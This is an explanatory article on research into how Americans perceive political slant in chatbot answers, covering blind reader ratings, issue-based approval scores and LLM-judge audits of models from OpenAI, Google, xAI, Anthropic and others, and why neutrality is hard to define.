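# How Users Perceive Political Slant in Chatbot Answers

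## What perceived slant is and how it is studied

Perceived slant is the political direction that readers say a chatbot's answer favours. Researchers have studied it with questions such as whether the United States should keep or abolish the death penalty. In *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics*, Harrison (2025) reports that a model from the Chinese company Alibaba answered that the country should abolish the death penalty because an execution gives nobody a second chance. The answer left out victims' families and the possibility that executions deter crime, and American readers saw it as left-leaning. A Google model gave strong arguments for both positions, acknowledged uncertainty and noted that the states remain divided.

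The Alibaba answer comes from a study that the political scientists Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall released in May 2025, in which more than 10,000 Americans rated answers from 24 models. Harrison describes Google's two-sided answer among those given after the researchers told the models to be neutral, so the model may not answer that way unprompted. *AI's Political Architecture*, Hall's essay on the same research, reports that readers scored an answer to the death-penalty question from Google's Gemini as neutral and one from Amazon's Nova as fairly right-slanted. Readers therefore placed different models' answers to the same question on the left, in the middle and on the right.

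Perceived slant has some practical importance. Hall estimates from his own survey that one in five Americans already ask ChatGPT about politics. Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026) note in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* that the White House demanded "ideologically neutral" AI from all government contractors in July 2025, and that companies have since tuned their models against various neutrality tests.

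Most of the evidence is American, so "left" in these studies means the left of US politics, and the issues are ones that divide Americans. Results also go out of date quickly, because ratings apply only to the versions people read and companies replace their models within months. In the ratings of May 2025, readers saw the strongest left slant in OpenAI's models. When Hall's team repeated the exercise with the major models available by late summer, Grok, from Elon Musk's company xAI, came out furthest to the left.

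### Perceived slant, measured slant and default answers

Measured slant is the political direction that researchers assign to answers without asking ordinary readers. They may score a model's replies to a political questionnaire, have trained coders classify its text, or use an LLM judge, a language model that scores the answers. Perceived and measured slant can differ for the same text. Hall reports that grades from language models often differ from how Americans see the same answers.

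A default answer is what a model produces when it has no instruction about political stance and no information about the user. Stray and colleagues came close to this by giving five models, among them GPT 5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, only minimal prompting beyond the question itself. The condition is hard to meet because the question can reveal something about the user. Someone who asks why the state still murders prisoners, for example, probably opposes the death penalty. In *Framing the Narrative*, Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) replaced one contested term with another while keeping the substance of the question the same, and in some cases the model's answer switched sides. A default answer is therefore best understood as the answer to one plainly worded version of a question.

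A neutrality instruction is text in a model's prompt that tells it to take no side. Researchers use them in experiments, and companies use them in products.

### How a language model comes to give a political answer

Several stages of development shape how a language model answers political questions. In pretraining, developers train the model to predict the next word across an enormous collection of text, much of it from the web. This produces a base model, which continues a passage in the style of its training text. Post-training turns the base model into a chatbot. Developers fine-tune it on example conversations and then adjust it towards answers that people prefer, often using a reward model, a separate model that predicts which answers people will like. The company that runs the chatbot usually adds a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that precedes every conversation. Each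 of these stages can change how the chatbot answers a question about the death penalty, even if nobody decides what the answer should be.

The training text leans left, at least in the collections that outsiders can inspect. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2025) uses language models to classify large samples of documents from the training data of three open models (OLMo 3, Falcon2 and Pythia) as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral. Most documents were neutral. In the main pretraining collection for OLMo 3, 3.84% leaned left and 2.17% leaned right. The imbalance was wider in the example conversations for fine-tuning, where 2.27% leaned left and 0.36% leaned right. Across all the collections, left-leaning documents were between 1.66 and about 6.3 times as common as right-leaning ones.

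Ceron and colleagues then compared the stances in the data with the models' stances on eight policy issues, such as migration and social welfare, and found a correlation of 0.88. The pattern was already present in most of the base models, which suggests that post-training did not create it. However, eight issues are a small sample, and a correlation does not prove that the text caused the models' stances. The models are also small by commercial standards, and the makers of the best-known chatbots do not make their training data available for this kind of count.

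A study of a different kind of preference points to post-training instead. In *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, Bladon and Bent (2026) tested seven small models before and after post-training, making them choose which of two countries had acted more justifiably in an invented dispute. Six of the seven base models were close to even-handed. After post-training, six of the seven families had shifted in the direction one would expect from the developer's home country or region. Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 went from roughly even odds to about 18 to 1 in favour of China. The result shows that later training can introduce a preference that was barely visible before. It does not overturn what Ceron and colleagues found about left and right, because it concerns rivalry between countries and, as Bladon and Bent concede, the base models may hold preferences that a forced choice fails to bring out.

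The two stages are also not fully separate. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) traces value biases in reward models to the pretrained models that developers build them from. If that is right, some of what post-training adds comes from pretraining, through the reward model.

Developers can also deliberately shape how a model handles politics. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes using reinforcement learning to reward answers that better match a list of chosen traits, some of which concern political even-handedness. It also says that the system prompt "can make a substantial difference" to Claude's responses, though it does not call the method foolproof. In a 2026 update on election safeguards, Anthropic says that its system prompts include explicit instructions on political neutrality in every conversation on Claude.ai. Users of that site therefore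 never see a default answer in the strict sense, and a study that queries the model without the system prompt may collect different text from what they read.

### Why a contested value question has no agreed zero

Evidence could in principle settle a factual question, while a value question depends on what people think matters more. In Stray and colleagues' example of climate policy, "is climate change occurring?" is a factual question and "do you favor carbon taxes?" is a value question. Whether to support the death penalty is also a value question. Two people can agree on how often courts convict the innocent and on what an execution costs, and still disagree because one gives more weight to retribution and the other to the fact that a wrongful execution can't be reversed.

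Factual questions and value questions overlap. Whether executions deter murder is a factual question, but it bears on the value question of whether the death penalty is right, and an answer can lean to one side by including or omitting it. Stray and colleagues suspect that most factual disputes are about which sources and interpretations to trust. Some moral questions also have an agreed answer. In February 2024 a user asked Gemini whether Hitler or Elon Musk's memes had done society more harm, and it replied that it was up to each individual to decide. Hall treats this reply as a plain failure, and hardly anyone would defend it as balanced. The difficulty arises when people's values conflict and each side has many supporters.

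For such questions, it is hard to say what counts as neutral. One candidate is the centre of a political questionnaire, but its position depends on which items the questionnaire includes. Another is the spread of public opinion, but a view's popularity does not make it neutral. Stray and colleagues point out that studies comparing models with these benchmarks do not argue that either is neutral.

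Taking a middle position does little to make an answer neutral. Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025) argue in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* that moderate views are a political position like any other. For example, a compromise that reserves execution for the worst murders still keeps the death penalty. Refusing to answer is not neutral either, in their view, because inaction implicitly favours the stronger side. Even a bare statement of current policy can read as an endorsement of it. Hall similarly concedes that neutral answers could reinforce the status quo.

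These arguments are strong objections to the idea of a perfectly neutral answer, but weaker objections to comparing answers. Fisher and colleagues do not claim otherwise, since they follow the philosopher Joseph Raz in treating neutrality as a matter of degree. By almost any standard, an answer that gives only the case for abolition is less neutral than one that also gives the case against. The arguments do show that calling an answer "slanted" is incomplete without saying for which reader or by what standard. Hall's team accepts that contested issues have no ground truth, uses American readers' judgement as its standard, and compares the models with one another.

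Relying on readers' perceptions has drawbacks. Hall acknowledges that readers may see an accurate statement as partisan or a false one as neutral, so his team has so far kept mostly to questions that facts alone cannot resolve. Partisans also tend to see even-handed coverage as biased against their own side, a pattern psychologists call hostile media perception.

### What each kind of study can show

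In a blind rating, readers do not know which model wrote an answer, so the reputation of a company or its owner cannot influence their judgement. The Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025) describes a blind paired comparison, in which Americans judged two anonymous answers to the same question against each other, across 30 political issues. Blind ratings show which way people think a text leans and how much Democrats and Republicans agree about it. They cannot show whether the readers are right, and they cover only the questions the researchers chose.

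Approval ratings measure whether people approve of an answer, not whether it leans. Stray and colleagues divided their readers by position on the issue and compared approval on the two sides. An answer that pleases one side much more than the other favours that side in a sense, even if no reader describes it as slanted. Measuring approval and measuring slant can also give different results, since a refusal to answer might show no slant and satisfy nobody.

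Dividing people by their opinion on each issue matters especially for the death penalty. Among the 7,434 Americans in the study by Stray and colleagues, opinions on it were only weakly related to whether people were liberal or conservative, so a reader who labels the abolitionist answer "left" may be a conservative who agrees with it. However, ratings of approval, fairness, bias and inclusion were all correlated, so approval ratings make it hard to distinguish a reader who thinks an answer is unfair from one who merely dislikes it.

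To show causation, researchers need an experiment that randomly assigns people to different conditions. They can vary the chatbot's answer, for instance by adding a neutrality instruction, or vary what people hear about the chatbot. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) told some of their American participants that the model was biased against their party. ChatGPT then persuaded those participants less than it persuaded a neutral control group. This finding concerns the effect of believing that ChatGPT is biased, whether or not it is.

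Opinion polls include people who may never have compared two chatbot answers. A good poll can measure how many people believe chatbots are biased and how that varies by party, but it cannot show what the belief is based on, which might be long use, news coverage or one memorable exchange.

Audits produce measured slant, and researchers can rerun them whenever a new model appears, whereas Hall considers surveys on the scale of his own too expensive to run regularly. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) is an audit that uses an LLM as the judge. The company gave its models about 500 prompts on 100 topics and used GPT-5 thinking to score the answers for five kinds of bias, such as stating political opinions as the model's own or covering only one side. The scoring has the same zero-point problem, since even the reference answers OpenAI wrote to illustrate its standard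 of objectivity did not score zero. Results also depend on the choice of judge. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* compares the grades that Claude and GPT-5 gave under the same grading prompt. In some cases Claude graded a pair of answers as uneven and GPT-5 disagreed. Anthropic's explanation is that the two models may weigh parts of the prompt differently.

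## Blind ratings of chatbot answers by Democrats, Republicans and independents

Most of what is known from blind ratings comes from a May 2025 study by Westwood, Grimmer and Hall, in which 10,007 respondents made 180,126 assessments of answers on 30 topics from 24 models by eight companies. Respondents, including many Democrats, saw nearly all the models as leaning left. Westwood's Polarization Research Lab at Dartmouth College made the data available for download.

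### From a question to a score

Earlier researchers had often given models political quizzes. Hall told Harrison that such quizzes do not resemble the way people use chatbots, so his team wrote questions that a user might type. The team also asked respondents what else they would ask a model and added some of their suggestions. Shibu (2025) reports in *These Are the Most (and Least) Biased AI Models* that one question was "Should the federal minimum wage be significantly increased or remain at its current level?" and that another asked whether the United States should enact additional tariffs on foreign goods. Other topics included gun control, school vouchers, birthright citizenship, transgender rights, defunding the police, and whether Europe and Russia are allies.

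Both questions name two options and give no hint of which the user prefers. Hall says the team wanted to start with how models handle political topics by default and leave leading questions and personalised answers for later work.

The researchers then put each question to each model with a short system prompt. *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?* (Schaul, 2026) describes a later Washington Post test that reused the study's questions and nearly all of this prompt. The prompt told the models to write at a ninth-grade level, avoid the first person, omit any title and not mention the prompt. The Post capped answers at 30 words, but the original study asked for longer ones. None of these instructions concerns political stance, so the models gave their default answers, though in an unusual format. In a separate condition, the researchers added an instruction to be neutral, which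 made readers see less slant.

In the blind comparison that followed, readers decided which answer in each pair was more biased, or whether both or neither were, according to Grimmer, who is quoted in Fox Business' *AI bias leans left in most instances, study finds*. The researchers then asked about the direction of the bias. Without the "both" and "neither" options, the study could have ranked the models but could not have shown whether any of them looked neutral.

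The researchers averaged the ratings into a score for each model. Negative scores mean readers saw a slant towards the Democrats, and positive scores a slant towards the Republicans. The ratings also show what share of a model's answers readers considered biased in either direction, which can be high even when the average is near zero.

Respondents contributed an average of exactly 18 assessments each. Descriptions of the sample differ slightly. Schaul and Hall both call it representative, with Schaul specifying that it was nationally representative, while Shibu describes a mix of Democrats and Republicans who used AI. The difference affects how to interpret the results, because a sample of AI users would show how current users see the answers, while a sample of all Americans would include people who might never ask a chatbot about politics.

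### An example with invented ratings

Suppose ten readers (four Republicans, four Democrats and two independents) compare two answers to the death-penalty question, one from Model A and one from Model B. Readers give an answer −1 if they think it slants left, +1 if they think it slants right, and 0 if they see no slant. The scoring is simplified, and all the ratings in the table are invented.

| Readers | Model A's answer | Average for A | Model B's answer | Average for B |
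|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 Republicans | 3 left, 1 no slant | −0.75 | 2 left, 2 no slant | −0.50 |
| 4 Democrats | 1 left, 3 no slant | −0.25 | 2 right, 2 no slant | +0.50 |
| 2 independents | 1 left, 1 no slant | −0.50 | 2 no slant | 0 |
| All 10 | 5 left, 5 no slant | −0.50 | 2 left, 2 right, 6 no slant | 0 |

Model A scores −0.50. Republicans see more slant in its answer than Democrats do, but both groups place it on the left. Model B scores zero. Four of the ten readers thought its answer was slanted, but the Republicans and Democrats among them disagreed about the direction, so their ratings cancelled out. A score of zero can therefore mean that readers found an answer neutral or that they were divided about it.

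Averaging across topics can also hide slant. If Model A scored −0.50 on the death penalty, −0.10 on tariffs and +0.30 on school vouchers, its average would be −0.10. That looks close to neutral, but readers would have seen a clear slant on two topics.

The scores also depend on the mix of readers. If six of the ten were Republicans and two were Democrats, with each group rating as before, Model B's score would fall from 0 to −0.20 for the same answer. If the sample is representative, a score of zero means that the American public as a whole sees no net slant.

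### Results by topic and by model

Harrison reports that readers saw nearly all the models' answers to 18 of the 30 questions as left-leaning. Both Republicans and Democrats saw them this way.

Fox Business gives figures for two models. OpenAI's o3 had an average score of −0.17, and readers saw its answers as slanted towards the Democrats on 27 topics and unslanted on the other three. An experimental version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro from March 2025 averaged −0.02. Readers saw its answers as slanted towards the Democrats on six topics, towards the Republicans on three, and unslanted on the other 21. Westwood, Grimmer and Hall also say that one widely used model leaned left on 24 of the 30 topics, but they do not name it in their summary. It is presumably not o3, whose count was 27.

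On a scale from −1 to +1, as in the invented example, a score of −0.17 would mean that "left" ratings of o3's answers outnumbered "right" ratings by 17 in every 100. That could happen if 30 readers said left, 13 said right and 57 saw no slant. A model can therefore be rated as left-leaning on almost every topic even when a large share of readers see no slant in a typical answer. The ratings are strong evidence that readers consistently see o3 as left-leaning, since they placed it on the left for 27 of 30 topics and never on the right, but weaker evidence that they see the slant as large.

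Gemini's answers may have a slight slant on some of the 21 topics where the study found none. If the researchers spread the assessments evenly over 24 models and 30 topics, each model received about 250 on each topic, or about 500 if every assessment covered both answers in a pair. If 40% of readers saw a slant in one direction or the other, the margin of error for one model on one topic would be roughly 0.06 to 0.08 either way on a scale from −1 to +1, so a small slant on a single topic could easily go undetected.

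Gemini showed a slant on nine of the 30 topics, which is probably too many to explain by chance alone. At the usual 5% threshold, a perfectly neutral model would falsely show a slant on one or two. Gemini's average seems to be near zero partly because readers found some answers neutral and partly because a few slants in opposite directions cancelled out.

### Differences between companies

When the researchers combined each company's models, OpenAI's had the strongest perceived slant, four times that of Google's, which had the weakest. Elon Musk's xAI had the second strongest, among both Democrats and Republicans, although it advertises its commitment to unbiased answers. Shibu places Anthropic, Meta, xAI and DeepSeek between OpenAI and Google, all leaning left to different degrees. According to Harrison, however, both DeepSeek and Google were statistically indistinguishable from neutral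 on average.

The four-to-one ratio is imprecise because Google's true score could be zero, and dividing by a number close to zero can give almost any ratio. The ratio also depends on which models are compared. Comparing o3 with Gemini 2.5 Pro gives 8.5 to one, because Gemini's score is only −0.02. The gap between those two models, 0.15, is a better measure of how differently readers saw them.

Nearly all models reportedly lean left, yet two of the eight companies are neutral. Part of the explanation is that the first finding counts models, and companies may not have contributed equal numbers of them. Grimmer told Fox Business that the study included a collection of different OpenAI models. A company with one or two models would add little to the count of 24 but would still be one of the eight companies.

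Fox Business reports that every model's estimate fell at least slightly to the left, which surprised the researchers. Gemini 2.5 Pro's estimate of −0.02, however, is so close to zero that sampling error might account for it. The most defensible summary is that all the estimates were left of zero and most were too large to be due to chance, but Google's and DeepSeek's averages could be. Fox Business's claim that all major language models "portray a left-wing bias" goes further, because it treats a score of −0.02 as the same kind of result as −0.17.

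OpenAI responded that its published rules for ChatGPT's behaviour require an objective point of view on political questions, and that users can customise it, so their experiences differ. The researchers replied that they had measured how the default answers look to users and had not studied the companies' motives. Both statements can be true, because a model instructed to be objective can still give answers that most readers place on the left. Meta had already said, when it released Llama 4 in April 2025, that leading models had historically leaned left on debated topics, and it blamed the training data.

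### Differences between the parties

Republicans saw a slant in the models of all eight companies, and Democrats saw a weaker slant in the models of seven. The two parties therefore disagreed much more about the strength of the slant than about its direction, a pattern known as relative hostile media perception. Independents also saw a slant on many topics.

The most informative part of the result is that Democrats also called the answers left-leaning. If only Republicans had done so, their dislike of the answers might have been the whole explanation, but Democrats had less reason to object to arguments for their own side. Westwood, Grimmer and Hall use this agreement to argue that readers were not simply mistaking facts for bias. It is some evidence for that, but Democrats may also think of some true statements as "Democratic" because Democratic politicians make them more often. The researchers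 also argue that their questions concern values, which is truer of the death penalty than of tariffs or the minimum wage, where much of the dispute is about effects on prices and jobs.

The party results are hard to reconcile with the company averages. Google and DeepSeek were both indistinguishable from neutral overall, but Democrats saw a slant in every company except one, so both parties must have seen a slant in at least one of these two. If both parties saw a statistically clear lean to the left, combining their ratings should make the lean clearer. Independents might have pulled the average back towards zero, but only if they were numerous or saw a slant to the right. More likely, the party counts and the company averages rest on different tests. For example, the party counts may include any estimate to the left of zero. It is safest to conclude that Democrats placed most companies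 on the left, without relying much on the exact count of seven.

Perceptions of slant also vary within each party. At a Hoover Institution conference at Stanford in March 2025, two months before the study came out, Westwood presented evidence that perceived slant varies with the reader's ideology and with the topic. He called political neutrality in technology "a moving target". A single score for a model averages over both kinds of variation, so it may not match how a strong conservative sees the model's answers on gun control or how a moderate Democrat sees its answers on tariffs.

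### The late-summer run

The second run, in late summer 2025, followed the same basic procedure. Grok scored furthest to the left, and *AI's Political Architecture* reports that every other major model except Gemini also scored as noticeably left-leaning. Hall gives the models' product names but not their version numbers, which makes the results harder to connect with specific releases.

Republicans again saw more left-wing slant in every model than Democrats or independents did. Democrats saw a left slant in three of the five models for which Hall gives results by party. These results support Hall's conclusion that partisanship does not entirely determine what people perceive, but three of five is too few to support his opening claim that even Democrats see a left-wing bias in almost all AI models.

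Grok's result surprised Hall because Musk is well known for disliking "woke" AI and Grok had recently caused a scandal by calling itself "MechaHitler". To show that the score was not a statistical accident, Hall did a check he describes as "quick and dirty", asking Grok more questions and reproducing its answers, which he regards as typical of the left. Hand-picked examples from one researcher add little to an average of many ratings, but they illustrate that a model can produce extreme right-wing statements in one setting and left-leaning policy answers in another.

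Readers in both runs saw left-leaning answers from most developers and placed Google's models closest to neutral. These findings are more reliable than the changes between runs, because in May the researchers ranked companies, each represented by the average of its models, while in late summer Hall compared individual models. Grok's move from second place to first could mean that its model moved away from the centre or that OpenAI's newer model moved towards it. The fall from seven companies out of eight to three models out of five is likewise not evidence that Democrats had come to see less slant.

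### How well the design supports the result

The study's main strength is that people judged actual answers to ordinary questions. Companies already let users give an answer a thumbs up or down, but the researchers told Fox Business that these ratings don't show whether a user was reacting to political slant or to something else. Asking directly about slant solves that problem, but it may also make people more likely to find bias because they were asked to look for it. The "neither" option reduces this risk but doesn't remove it.

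Even when the models' names are hidden, readers' opinions of AI in general can affect their ratings. A reader who has heard that chatbots lean left, and knows that a chatbot wrote the text, may see a left slant more readily than a right one. This would push every model's score in the same direction, so it would affect how far the scores are from zero more than how the models rank. It is unlikely to explain the whole result, since readers found no slant in most of Gemini's answers and saw some AI answers as leaning right, including Amazon Nova's answer on the death penalty.

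Paired comparison has a similar effect on the scores. When a reader says that one answer is "more biased", a mild slant in the other may go unrecorded. The same answer could look neutral beside a strongly partisan one and slanted beside a careful survey of both sides. Pairing each model with many others reduces this effect somewhat, but a model's score still depends partly on which models it is compared with. A score from the May comparison of 24 models therefore cannot be compared directly with one from a later run that included different models.

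The format of the answers may have mattered more. A short answer has room for only some arguments, and leaving one out can make it look one-sided. Anthropic raised this objection to the Washington Post's test, saying that Claude usually has more space for context when it discusses politics. The objection is weaker against the original study, which allowed longer answers, but it still applies to some degree. The ban on the first person may also have had an effect, because chatbots often introduce a political answer by saying that they hold no opinions or can describe both sides, and the most natural way to say this uses "I". However, the format cannot explain the differences between models, because all of them received the same instructions and readers still found the answers from Google's close to neutral.

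Each rating also covered a single answer to a single question. In a real conversation, the user can ask for the other side's arguments, and the chatbot may supply them. A follow-up can also increase the slant if the chatbot begins to agree with the user. Blind ratings of single answers cannot show which happens more often. Models also vary their wording, and sometimes their position, each time they answer, but when Schaul put every question to newer models five times, the overall shares of left-leaning and right-leaning arguments remained relatively stable.

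The choice of topics probably affects the scores as much as the format does. The Polarization Research Lab describes the 30 topics as among the most salient in American politics, but salient topics are not necessarily balanced. Some questions are about changes the left favours, such as a large rise in the minimum wage, and others are about changes the right favours, such as school vouchers. Since a model's score is an average over topics, replacing a few of them could move it. One question, which the Post reused from the study, is whether the United States should use its military to conquer new territory for resources. In the Post's test, only Gemini offered an argument in favour. If readers count opposition to conquest as left-leaning, a model can be scored as left-leaning for stating a view that many conservatives share. The results for individual topics are therefore more informative than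 the average, and because readers agreed on 18 of the 30 topics, a handful of odd questions is unlikely to have produced the overall pattern.

The results may not hold outside the United States. Single-payer health care is a left-wing proposal in American politics, but right-wing parties in Britain and Canada also accept publicly funded health care. British readers might not rate an answer supporting it as slanted.

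The age of the evidence is a more serious limitation. OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, so readers rated it in the few weeks before the study appeared, and the late-summer run appears to be the latest the team has described. Schaul's test in June 2026 used the same questions on newer models, but a reporter classified the answers, so it cannot update the public's ratings. The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* lists the test's results by version. GPT-5.5 gave only left-leaning arguments in 80% of its answers, while Gemini 3.1 Pro presented both sides in 93%. *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left wing bias*, on the forum LessWrong, disputes the Post's method. Still, the contrast between OpenAI and Google resembles the one readers saw in May 2025, which is some reason to think it outlasted the models they rated.

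## Approval ratings from people on opposite sides of an issue

In a study published in May 2026, Stray and colleagues asked 7,434 Americans to read chatbot answers on 20 contested policy issues and compared approval on the two sides of each issue. They published the data with the study under the name PARETO. The liberal side approved of the default answers from GPT, Claude, Gemini and Llama more than the conservative side did. The two sides rated Grok's answers about equally, but neither side approved of them much.

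### From a Reddit post to an approval score

The issues include abortion, gun control, school vouchers and a universal basic income, and all of them are questions of values. The researchers took the two sides of each issue from questions pollsters already use. For example, a person either favours or opposes the death penalty for people convicted of murder.

The researchers took the questions for the models from Reddit because they wanted some as loaded as those real users ask. Nearly all were real posts with light editing. They chose ten for each issue, two at each of five levels from "strongly for" to "strongly against", for a total of 200. One neutral question was "Do you agree or disagree with the death penalty?" In a strongly charged one, someone wanted to know whether immigration officers could arrest a neighbour who had spoken Spanish and slammed a door.

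Each question received eight answers, 1,600 in total. Five were default answers, one each from GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash Preview, the non-reasoning version of Grok 4.1, and Meta's Llama Maverick. GPT-5.4 was also told to write three more, two that argued for one side and one that gave both sides equal space. For the default answers, the prompt asked only for 150 words with light formatting. The researchers turned off the models' extended reasoning. They also removed bold type and headings so that readers would judge the content more than the presentation. A paying user with reasoning turned on may see different answers.

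The participants came from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Each was randomly assigned four issues. For each issue, they stated their own position, read a question and one answer to it, rated how much they agreed with seven statements, and wrote a comment. The screen attributed the answer to "an AI" without naming the model. In total, 7,434 people gave 208,152 ratings, seven for each of the four answers they read.

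The main results use ratings of the statement "I approve of this AI response". Strong disagreement counts as 0, "neither agree nor disagree" as 0.5, agreement as 0.75, and strong agreement as 1. The scores are averages of these ratings, so 0.60 does not mean that 60% of people approved. Ten readers would produce a score of 0.60 if four agreed and six were undecided, or if eight agreed and two strongly disagreed.

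### Why the study used positions on issues and approval

A person's party doesn't reliably predict what they think about a particular issue. Most participants took the liberal position on some of their four issues and the conservative position on others. Opinions on labour unions and the death penalty had little to do with the general divide between liberals and conservatives. The "conservative side" in the results therefore means everyone who took the more conservative position on that issue, whatever their party.

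Because the researchers averaged each side separately, a score also does not depend on how many people from each side took part, whereas an average slant rating does. The sample's political mix was set at 45% conservatives, 15% moderates and 40% liberals. Participants were mostly female and fairly young, but age, sex and ethnicity made little difference to approval. People stated their position just before they read the answer, which may have made them judge it more as supporters of a side than they would have in everyday use.

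The researchers chose approval based on conflict mediation theory, in which a neutral party is useful because both sides trust it. Approval correlated strongly with trust in the AI and willingness to use it again. In *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI*, Stray (2025) had already rejected the alternative of a chatbot that never changes anyone's mind, because it would have to hide good arguments from its users.

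Stray's earlier proposal, however, used "approval" in a narrower sense. He wanted to ask people whether an answer fairly represented their view among others, and he explicitly distinguished this from asking whether it was the text they wanted. The wording "I approve of this AI response" does not make that distinction, although the study also asked whether the answer included the reader's view. The distinction also matters in *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026), which uses a benchmark where an LLM judge predicts how well an answer represents a particular person, on a scale from 1 to 5. The researchers changed the judge's instructions to reward an answer for including that person's view among others, and they acknowledge that this changed what the benchmark measures.

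### Maximum equal approval

Stray and colleagues define a neutral answer as one that both sides approve of equally and as much as possible. For a given question, let s₁(y) be one side's average approval of an answer y, and let s₂(y) be the other side's. The Pareto frontier, P, is the set of answers that nobody can improve on for one side without losing approval on the other. The answer with maximum equal approval, m, is the one on the frontier with the smallest gap between the sides:

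m = arg min |s₁(y) − s₂(y)|, for y in P

Suppose four answers on the death penalty receive the following invented scores, with supporters' approval first: 0.80 and 0.40, 0.65 and 0.65, 0.60 and 0.70, and 0.50 and 0.50. The fourth answer scores equally with both sides, but it is not on the frontier because both sides rate the second answer higher. The other three are on the frontier because switching from any one of them to another lowers one side's approval. The second answer, which scores 0.65 with both sides, has maximum equal approval.

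The frontier requirement stops a bland answer from winning just because both sides dislike it equally. If the possible answers differ by small enough steps, exactly one point on the frontier has equal approval from both sides, because when two answers are both even, the better-liked one keeps the other off the frontier. In practice, the researchers had eight kinds of answer per issue and chose the one on the frontier with the smallest gap in approval between the two sides. Measuring the gap as a ratio, or maximising the lower of the two scores, gave almost the same winners.

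The definition doesn't need a left–right scale, but someone still has to decide which sides count. Stray would include positions that many people hold, which leaves hard cases such as belief in a flat Earth. Another objection is that treating the sides equally favours whichever already has more power. Stray and colleagues reply that equal weight helps minorities, since a small group counts as much as a large one, and that people often disagree about which side has more power. They also expect the standard to encourage accuracy, because each side will object to misleading arguments from the other. They have not tested this, and both sides could approve of an answer that repeats an error they share. The standard is best seen as one of the "political neutrality approximations" that Stanford HAI's *Toward Political Neutrality in AI* recommends that researchers study.

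### Approval of default answers

The table shows average approval of each model's default answers across the 20 issues, and how often those answers were on the frontier.

| Model | Conservative side | Liberal side | Average difference | Issues on the frontier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.64 | 0.70 | −0.06 | 65% |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 0.62 | 0.69 | −0.07 | 35% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.60 | 0.72 | −0.12 | 75% |
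| Grok 4.1 Non-reasoning | 0.60 | 0.61 | −0.01 | 5% |
| Llama Maverick | 0.59 | 0.70 | −0.10 | 50% |

Approval was significantly higher among people on the liberal side for every model except Grok. The differences are modest on a scale from 0 to 1. Even GPT's score of 0.60 among people on the conservative side is above the midpoint, so the typical reader on that side was mildly positive about the answers.

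GPT had both the largest approval gap between the sides and the best record on the frontier. An answer is on the frontier if no rival answer got more approval from one side without getting less from the other. This doesn't show that the answer is fair, because strong approval from one side can be enough to put it there. GPT's default answers had the highest average approval on the liberal side of the five models, so a rival could rarely match them there and also do better with conservatives.

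Grok's answers, by contrast, scored lower on average than Claude's and Gemini's with people on both sides. They were on the frontier for only one issue in 20 and never had maximum equal approval.

Grok's ratings also differed between the two sides on individual issues. The liberal side rated it higher on abortion, affirmative action and a universal basic income, while the conservative side rated it higher on deportation, transgender athletes and taxes on the wealthy. The typical size of these gaps can be estimated from the published averages. If the two sides had given equal ratings on every issue, the lower of their two scores would have averaged about 0.60. It averaged 0.56, which implies a typical gap of about 0.09 on any one issue. The same calculation gives about 0.08 for Claude and 0.09 for Gemini. Grok's average difference is near zero mainly because the gaps favoring each side cancel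 out.

A later version, Grok 4.3, shows a similar pattern. Business Today's *Are AI chatbots politically biased?* reports that in the Washington Post's test, 40% of Grok's answers contained only left-leaning arguments, 33% only right-leaning ones and 27% both. The Decoder says it took an exclusively right-leaning position on transgender rights. The test did not rely on readers' ratings, so it is separate evidence that Grok takes different sides on different issues.

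### Differences between issues and between questions

On every issue, at least one of the eight kinds of answer scored above 0.60 with both sides, so people who disagree about a policy can approve of the same text about it. The best answers on hate speech and school vouchers reached 0.70 on both sides, but it was harder to get high approval from both sides on abortion and health care.

On those two easier issues, most of the models' default answers also got higher approval from the conservative side. For hate speech, the law may be part of the reason. The conservative position in the study is that the First Amendment should protect hate speech, and the Supreme Court has repeatedly ruled that it does, so that side might approve of an answer that simply explains current law. This explanation would not work for school vouchers, where the dispute is about whether to spend public money on private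 schooling.

Results for a single model on a single issue are much less certain than the averages. About 186 people rated each model's answers on each issue, or roughly 93 per side if the sides were equal. Assuming individual ratings had a standard deviation of 0.3, the margin of error for the gap between the sides would be about ±0.09. Many of the gaps on individual issues could therefore be due to chance, and so could a model's place on the frontier for a particular issue. Grok was on the frontier for one issue and GPT for 15, a difference too large to dismiss as chance, but GPT's lead over Claude, which was on it for 13, is weak evidence of a real difference.

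Answers to charged questions received significantly lower approval than answers to neutral ones, and the drop was especially clear for default answers. Tests that use only neutral questions may therefore make chatbots look better than they do in ordinary use. The result doesn't show that loaded wording alone caused the drop, because the charged questions also differed in content. For example, a question about having a neighbour arrested is angrier than a neutral one about deportation policy, but it also has a different subject.

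Approval can also conflict with other standards of neutrality when a question is loaded. In *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026), senior experts drew up editorial rules for judging neutrality, on the grounds that no single scale can capture it. One rule requires a model to correct a loaded premise without overcorrecting. A model that follows this rule may lose approval, because one of the more common complaints in the PARETO comments was that an answer ignored the user's perspective, and the researchers included in that category answers that corrected a question's premise instead of engaging with it. The experts also consider it neutral to argue for a perspective when the user asks for it, and they count a refusal as a failure. A one-sided essay written on request would therefore pass their test even if half the public disapproved of it.

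### What people liked and disliked

The comments give some idea of what approval ratings measure. Stray and colleagues counted an answer as clearly liked if a reader's average rating over the seven statements was at least 0.75, and as clearly disliked if it was at most 0.25. Readers clearly liked 37% of the default answers they saw and clearly disliked 7%. GPT-5 and the researchers listed common reasons from samples of the comments, and a smaller model, GPT-5.4-mini, then marked which reasons appeared in each comment.

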